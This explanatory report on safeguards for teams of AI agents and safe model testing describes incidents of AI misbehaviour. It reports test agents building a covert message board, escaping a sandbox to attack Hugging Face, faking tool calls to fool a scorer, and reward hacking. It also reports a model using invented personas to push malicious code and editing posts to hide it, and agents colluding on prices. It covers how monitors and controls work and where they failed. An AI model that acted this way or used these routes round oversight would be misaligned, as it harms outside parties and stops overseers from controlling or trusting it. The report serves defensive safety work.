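Making agents trust each other more would also make them easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this risk with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent that dismisses a lone dissenter will resist a liar, but it will also ignore the only reviewer that read the file. Reviewers should therefore attach evidence for their claims, so that other agents or ordinary software can check it.

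### A thousand copies of one model

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". Different models can make the same mistakes too. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

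How much correlation between agents matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a team runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful during a job. If the agents are independent, the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance of any harm is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 agents would cause it together.

Real agents will fall somewhere in between. The middle row of the table assumes that about half of each agent's risk comes from a flaw that affects every copy at once, and the rest is independent.

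| | Chance of at least one harmful act | Chance that all 1,000 agents act | Average number of harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | Practically zero | 1 |
| Half shared | 39% | 0.05% | About 1 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

The average is about the same in every row, so a team can't use it to judge which case is worse. Independent agents are far more dangerous if a single act, such as publishing the company's only signing key, is enough for a disaster. If the team can repair a few accidents but not hundreds, correlation is the greater danger, because the chance of ten or more harmful acts is only about one in nine million when agents are independent.

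Reid and colleagues suggest mixing models so that the agents don't all share the same blind spots. This makes a mass failure less likely, but if the average risk per agent stays the same, it makes it more likely that at least one agent will fail. Mixing models is therefore most useful for reviewers, since a reviewer from a different company is more likely to notice what the working agents missed. It isn't reliable protection, because the agents in AI Village came from several companies and still believed the contact list existed.

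Starting agents gradually also helps against flaws they share. If a shared flaw shows up early in each agent's work, starting ten agents and waiting before adding more limits the harm to those ten. This does little against independent failures. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, ten agents have only about a 1% chance of revealing a failure. A run of 1,000 copies without failures can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts as only one trial if all the copies would have failed together.

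The 0.1% is an assumption, and the real rate may be much higher when agents are under pressure. Help Net Security reports that when Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Opus 5.5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 5.1%. At 5.1%, at least one such act would be more likely than not in a team of 14 or more independent agents. But most of those scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so the rate should be far lower in ordinary work.

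### Harm in small pieces

Agents can also combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful result. For example, one subagent might list the files that contain customers' email addresses, another might compress those files, and a third might upload the archive to a "backup" server. A classifier that sees one subagent at a time might approve all three steps, even though nobody asked for customer data to leave the company.

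Human attackers already divide their work among several AI agents. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) cites a September 2026 Anthropic threat report on an operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which the attackers did this and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation shows that splitting up the work is a practical way to attack, but not that a company's own agents will do it unprompted.

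In November, Anthropic opened a beta of a monitoring system that looks for patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a case listing the conversations involved for the customer's security team to review. The system is for detecting misuse, but a monitor for a team of agents could use the same approach to catch accidents. For example, it might add up the data that subagents send out during one job and raise an alarm if the total is unusually large.

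Groups of agents need monitoring even when messages between them are blocked. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market as rival sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Agents may also find unintended channels, as happened in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

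A monitor needs logs that link every action to the original request. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy its own identity and recording its actions, its messages and the work it hands over. In the earlier example, a useful entry would show that subagent 14 uploaded the archive, that subagent 3 had started subagent 14, and that the job began with a request for a weekly sales report. If the three subagents shared one account, the log would show only that the account had listed, compressed and uploaded files.

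As with a single agent, the log should be stored where the agents can't edit it. In Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps the log separate from both the harness and the sandbox.

Harm can come from many steps that are each reasonable on their own, so people may not be able to trace it to one agent even with a complete log. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend naming the people responsible for a system before anything goes wrong.

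### How Anthropic ran 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an unusually large team and its safeguards. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They ran on an early version of Fable 5.2 and received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with 47 results from an earlier proof. Nobody told them how to organize the work, apart from assigning the roles of lead and helper.

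Each agent had its own small virtual machine with no internet access. Its only connection was to a gateway outside the machine, which passed requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. The agents wrote on separate branches and asked to merge their work into the main one, where a grader checked the proofs.

A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. This was stricter than auto mode in Claude Code, where edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. A separate monitor reviewed all of the team's actions offline. This kind of monitor can look for patterns across many agents, but it can't stop an action that has already run.

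Separate machines also made the work possible. In earlier attempts with about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving every subagent its own sandbox may therefore improve reliability as well as safety.

People couldn't have approved the actions one by one. If each of the 1,000 agents took 1,000 actions and 7.2% of those actions needed review, the rate in OpenAI's internal use of Codex, people would have 72,000 requests to review. At 30 seconds each, that would take 600 hours. With this many agents, people can set the limits and investigate alarms, but automated checks have to handle nearly everything else.

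The task was also well suited to safe teamwork, and Martin calls it a toy experiment. The agents didn't need the internet or private data, and they wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. An agent could leave a false note in the shared database and mislead the others, much as the empty file did in AI Village, but the grader would still reject a false proof.

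Most work has no such check. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* reports that more than 1,000 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days. The system starts up and works, but that doesn't prove it has no security flaws.

### Does teamwork have to come last?

Teams have good reasons to try several agents early. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Fable 5 achieved 96% of its usual performance at 46% of the cost on one benchmark when it planned the work and cheaper Sonnet 5 agents carried it out. But delegation can also be expensive. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reports that Anthropic's research system, in which subagents search for information and summarize it for a lead agent, uses about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat. Anthropic considers this design less suitable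 for tasks whose steps all depend on each other, as they often do in programming.

Ordinary companies have too little experience with teams of agents to settle when to start using them. Reid and colleagues consulted several companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents, mainly excepting coding tools. They advise considering first whether a fixed sequence of model calls would be enough, since it leaves fewer decisions to the agents.

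What the subagents can do matters more for safety than how many there are. For example, the agent that fixes a bug and opens a pull request could safely have two helpers quite early. One reads documentation on the web, and the other, which has no network connection, runs tests on a copy of the code. Neither has credentials, and neither can start more agents or message the other. Both return their results as short forms, and they share the job's original budget of $10. Only the orchestrator can send changes to the Git proxy, and a person still reviews the result.

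This team could be safer than a single agent that both browses the web and edits the code. An attacker who hijacks the web reader controls an agent that can't access the project. The reader could still return a misleading answer, so the orchestrator should treat the form it returns as untrusted. The team also has to keep each helper's limits in place, even when it would be convenient to let the web reader fix a small error itself.

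Other kinds of teamwork should wait for their own phase gates, especially those in which several agents change the same live system, subagents start more subagents, or all agents can edit a shared long-term memory. Working with agents from other organizations requires even more caution, because no single company can shut down the whole group or read all of its logs. A company can end up in this position without changing any code, for instance when a customer starts using an agent to write to the company's support agent. The two agents then form a multi-agent system that the company only partly controls.

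Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system in a sandbox, starting with few agents and a limited set of actions, and then introducing faults. For the pull-request team, someone could make the web reader return a false answer, give both helpers contradictory instructions, and shut down the orchestrator during a job. The team can add a third helper once the orchestrator catches the false answer, the contradiction reaches a person, and both helpers stop when the orchestrator does.

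## Do safeguards have to come before internal testing too?

Testing a team of agents in a sandbox only works if the agents can't get out. Phased plans usually treat testing as safe because the agent has no customers yet, so developers may leave monitoring and strict network limits until launch. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was only testing escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, but several human decisions gave them the time and opportunity to do so.

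### What OpenAI left out of the test, and why

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent attacks a target program and tries to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide which safeguards it needs.

OpenAI's products use filters to block dangerous hacking requests. According to its technical report, OpenAI left these filters off during testing to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without Auto-review or the standing instructions that encourage Codex to stay within bounds.

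OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. Using them would not have made the evaluations less accurate, because a monitor that only reads and raises alarms doesn't change the agent's score.

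The main protection was isolating each agent in its own container without direct internet access. Many tasks required software packages, so OpenAI let the agents use an internal package service that could download from the internet. Many agents shared one login for it. The service was therefore a possible route to the internet and a place where one agent could leave something for another.

### Warnings in May and June

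On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to reach the files through the package service, and left a file there in the process. Four days later, an agent in another training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet.

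An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the next stage of the incident didn't know how significant these findings were, or even that the board existed.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. The alarm worked, and the responders understood much of what it meant, but OpenAI had no clear rule that such a finding must end a test.

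### The decision to resume

The agents' heavy use of the package service made it crash late on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and discovered that agents had administrator control. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

These were reasonable repairs for a security flaw, but they didn't address the agents' behaviour. Agents that were supposed to work alone had cooperated to get around their limits, and OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood why. A phase gate could have required OpenAI to explain the cooperation, as well as repair the flaw, before restarting.

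Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that outside investigators examined. They soon had a new message board, then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They combined these with unknown flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

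Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alarm about unusual credential use led OpenAI to investigate. By then, agents were also attacking its internal research systems, and that day they gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and it informed Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI detected the problem 11 days after the agents regained internet access and six days after Hugging Face shut them out.

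### How OpenAI explains the behaviour

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and traces much of what went wrong to this training.

The model had sometimes earned rewards by taking shortcuts. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own version's outputs with those of a hidden original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Rewarding a shortcut makes similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that the model had tried to probe the surrounding systems more and more often during one of its training runs.

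The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that at least one model had solved. Agents allowed to reason more were also more likely to find and use the board.

OpenAI attributes the message board to multi-agent training, in which models learn to share work through an official tool. It thinks agents without the tool kept the habit and left notes wherever others might find them. The agents also adopted each other's goals. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because this went beyond its task, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

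This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI put it together by searching old records for behaviour it already knew about. The records don't show how much each cause contributed or whether removing one would have prevented the attack.

### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

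The investigators agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. They cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. This is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved, possibly because models had "solved" some impossible tasks in an unintended way.

OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR gives a different motive. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, so they no longer needed the answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

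OpenAI's shorter account also describes this mistake, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. The disagreement still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better wouldn't have stopped agents that already had them. Letting agents report a task as impossible without losing credit might have done more.

The two accounts also differ on whether agents altered their records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The investigators found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to trick the automated scorer rather than people. Subtler fakes would have been harder to spot. A team should therefore also record commands and connections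 from outside the agent's machine, so it can compare the two records.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of conditions. The investigators couldn't test this claim because wider patterns were outside their scope. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one, models again used a software repository as a message board, so some of the behaviour behind the attack wasn't unique to that test, even if the attack itself was exceptional.

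The investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact confidential information. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the decisions on 27 June and 7 July comes from OpenAI.

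### What OpenAI changed

By late August, OpenAI had announced changes to most of the weak points in this sequence.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The package service gave agents a way out | OpenAI removed it from the research environment, and requires virtual machines and two independent layers of network limits for high-risk work |
| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning | Monitoring is now mandatory for all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
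| Staff could let a run continue after a serious alarm | Severe alarms page staff at any hour, and they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Warnings didn't reach the right people | Clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it |
| Training rewarded shortcuts and persistence | More training that rewards agents for recognizing broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping, and that teaches them to distrust unauthorized instructions |

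OpenAI also shut down the main model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It held off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, while it gathered more evidence. Some measures were still in development, including a tool that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alarm.

The 30-minute rule could have made the most difference. The staff on duty on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, had confirmed the alarm through their own investigation. If they had also classed it as severe, the rule would have required them to pause the run.

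OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI has studied this incident closely while improving its monitors. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it.

### The UK test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents didn't need to escape to reach the internet, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker.

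In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a rate of up to about 7%.

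In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The unauthorized actions began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't raise an alarm until 28 July, when it detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour, but nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened.

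AISI admits that it accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents misbehaved in some runs without this fault. Internet access is no longer standard in these tests. AISI is also adding checks that each task is solvable and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

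Other tests went wrong because nobody knew the agents were online. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the testing company Irregular had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic later raised the count to four, after a much larger search found no others as serious. These figures don't show how often Claude would attack if it had the chance, because in most of the tests it presumably had no internet access.

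| Test | Intended internet access | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Blocked | Agents found a way around the block |
| AISI's hacking challenge | Open | Agents used it against real people |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Blocked | A configuration error left it open |

### What the replays found

AISI later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. Researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. They repeatedly edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. These edits didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

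Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It frequently decided that the targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

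The model was right that the targets in the replays were simulated, whatever the summary told it, so the attack rate is an uncertain guide to how often it would attack a real person. The faulty reasoning is more worrying, because the original incident involved the same reasoning about real people. The model also never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real.

A warning in the prompt that the systems are real is therefore a weak safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. The model may also think this when the systems are real.

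### When evaluators have to remove safeguards

Evaluators have good reason to switch off some safeguards. If a filter blocks every hacking request, testing the filtered model shows how well the filter works, but not what an attacker could do after getting around it. A developer that never measures this can't tell how strong its filter needs to be. Even the investigators from METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI to turn off its hacking filters before they could use GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack.

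This justifies removing only the safeguards that would distort the measurement. Many others can stay on, and some should be stricter than usual because the agent is more dangerous without its filters.

| Safeguard | Effect on the measurement | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter against misuse | Hides the ability being tested | Off |
| Action classifier | May block steps the task requires | Record its verdicts, but block only actions that would leave the test environment |
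| Instruction to stay inside the test environment | Probably small | On |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | None, if the agent gets no feedback from it | On, with someone ready to respond |
| Network limits and separate machines | Small, if the necessary tools are already installed | Stricter than usual |

The instruction deserves more attention than it got in either incident. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that its Codex customers use. The agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI doesn't report how this affected their scores. If the scores changed little, future tests could keep the instructions. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

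But a model can easily reason its way around an instruction, as the replays show. AISI (2026) therefore recommends that test environments prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Isolation, live monitoring and stopping rules

Suppose the team with the pull-request agent switches off its action classifier for a week of tests to measure how often prompt injections succeed without it. The agent normally uses a package mirror, but OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service with a similar purpose. For this test, it is safer to install every package beforehand and disconnect the mirror. The team can also save copies of the web pages the agent needs and plant the injections in those.

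Each run should have its own virtual machine, with no shared folder, login or service through which agents could leave notes. The credentials inside should be fake and should raise an alarm if anyone tries to use them. Before the test, a person should try to reach the internet from inside the virtual machine. That check might have caught the mistake in Anthropic's tests with Irregular.

Isolation makes some tests less realistic, and an offline test can't measure how well an agent researches a target online. The team can test everything else offline first. If it still needs an online test, it can allow a short list of websites and run a few agents at a time while someone watches. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which made it far more likely that one would find a way out and tell the others.

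Live monitoring has to be faster than the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An hour would have been quick enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which took days to develop. But monitoring at this speed, like an emergency stop, would be too slow to prevent a single leak, so the network limits still matter.

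The team should write its stopping rules before the first run, when nobody is worried about losing results. It could agree to stop all runs if an agent:

- contacts any address outside the test environment
- uses a credential that the team didn't give it
- exchanges information with an agent that is supposed to be working alone
- changes its own logs or the program that scores it

The person who decides whether to stop testing shouldn't be the one waiting for the results. Some alarms will be false, but a false alarm does less harm during testing than after release, because no customer depends on the agent yet. Before restarting, the team should be able to explain why the agent overstepped its limits, and should run a small batch to check that it no longer does. If the task is impossible, the team should remove it or accept "this can't be done" as a correct answer.

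Most teams don't need precautions on OpenAI's scale, because they test a few agents on ordinary tasks and keep the model provider's filters on. They still need the basic controls in place before their first tests, since an agent with a live password can delete a real database as easily during a test as after launch.

### Do better-behaved models need less isolation?

Newer models seem less likely to break out. In Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox at a rate of 39%, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Most of the test's scenarios resembled the impossible tasks in ExploitGym.

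Some of that fall may have occurred because models suspected they were being tested, and the same doubt applies to the UK incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

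Even if the 3.1% rate is accurate, it is too high to rely on in a large test. Suppose an evaluation launches 10,000 agents and 22% of them receive a task they can't solve. At that rate, about 68 of them would still go outside the sandbox if they could, compared with about 860 at the old rate. OpenAI's agents needed only one of them to find a way out and post it on the message board.

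## What do company policies, standards and laws require to come first?

OpenAI and AISI tightened their testing rules only after agents had attacked outside systems. A rule written beforehand can require a safeguard to be in place before a developer trains a model, lets its own staff use it or releases it. Most published rules concentrate on release and contain less about training and internal testing, where the July attack on Hugging Face began. They also mostly concern extreme harm, so little in them applies to a team whose agent might delete a customer's database.

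### When a capability triggers a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, sets two thresholds for abilities that could cause severe harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

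In August 2026, OpenAI applied the stricter rule to Astra, an upcoming model. At the Critical level for cybersecurity, a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had reached this level, but couldn't rule it out. It paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and promised to ask government agencies and independent organizations to evaluate the model before deployment. It is safer to act when a model might have reached a threshold than to wait for confirmation, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities.

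But a safeguard that depends on a test result can't protect the test itself, as the escape from ExploitGym showed. Some controls therefore have to be in place before anyone knows how capable the model is.

### What happens if the safeguard isn't ready

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this unconditional commitment in February 2026.

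In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
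- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic would still "strongly consider" a pause, but it hasn't committed to one. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. This may be right about the total risk to the world, but a condition that depends on competitors makes a weak phase gate, because a company under pressure can usually point to a less careful rival.

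OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal use.

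Anthropic's public analysis can come later than that. If Anthropic determines that a model its staff already use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, from misalignment or from automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outsiders may therefore learn of the risks only after weeks of internal use. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on that review.

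### How OpenAI moved its safeguards earlier

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) commits the company to keeping its standards for monitoring, alignment and security ahead of the risks of developing and testing models internally. To catch up, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research systems and tested them with simulated attacks. A significant number of projects involving Astra were still on hold when the statement appeared. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, which is sensible because the pause would last longer if safety research stopped too.

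From 7 August, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, whatever the purpose. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A similar overhead would add at most $2 per session for the pull-request agent, which had a budget of $10 per session.

The new order didn't guarantee that each safeguard worked. On 20 September, a research model in training got past the network isolation and gained limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The control is part of the systems that run the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

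OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This is close to the basics-first plan because the controls that work even if the model misbehaves come first.

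OpenAI also thinks structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though for now this is only its position. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a full safety case as an aspiration, and OpenAI is still working on a framework for it.

### Why a deleted database falls outside these frameworks

None of these thresholds would have stopped the agents that deleted live databases at SaaStr and PocketOS. Losing a company's bookings is far less serious than the harms Anthropic and OpenAI describe. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or the destabilization of global systems. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

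The closest match in Anthropic's policy is its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers models with extensive access to sensitive assets. The recommended controls include restricted access, code review and monitoring. These would also prevent ordinary accidents, but the policy recommends them to address sabotage that could make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

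The companies have other safeguards for everyday failures, such as auto mode and the Codex sandbox, but their frameworks don't make release depend on them. Anthropic could follow its policy fully and still ship a coding agent with the sandbox off by default, as it has done with Claude Code. A team that builds on these models therefore needs its own requirements for release.

### Who decides that a safeguard is good enough

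| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Outside review | Required if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for it | Independent assessments of safety controls, agreed in an accord with the White House |

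At Anthropic, the board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. The decision needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous.

The companies also judge whether their own models have crossed a threshold, and the evidence can be ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that the model had, and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like.

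The same question came up in November with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, disputes Anthropic's decision that the model didn't cross the current threshold. It cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. This doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because the estimate was for a different internal model and the threshold requires AI capabilities to advance twice as fast, which may not happen even if research work goes twice as fast. But the estimate is close enough to the threshold that a company with a commercial interest in the answer shouldn't be the only judge.

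Some outside organizations get early access to models. Help Net Security reports that AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. In November, OpenAI gave four organizations access to internal models, data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

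These evaluators are limited in what they can see and publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi thinks this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The evaluators' job is to assess and report, so OpenAI still decides whether to continue.

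### Official advice on agents

Governments and researchers have published advice that applies more directly to ordinary agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles, grouped by stage, for managing the risks of agents.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
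| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

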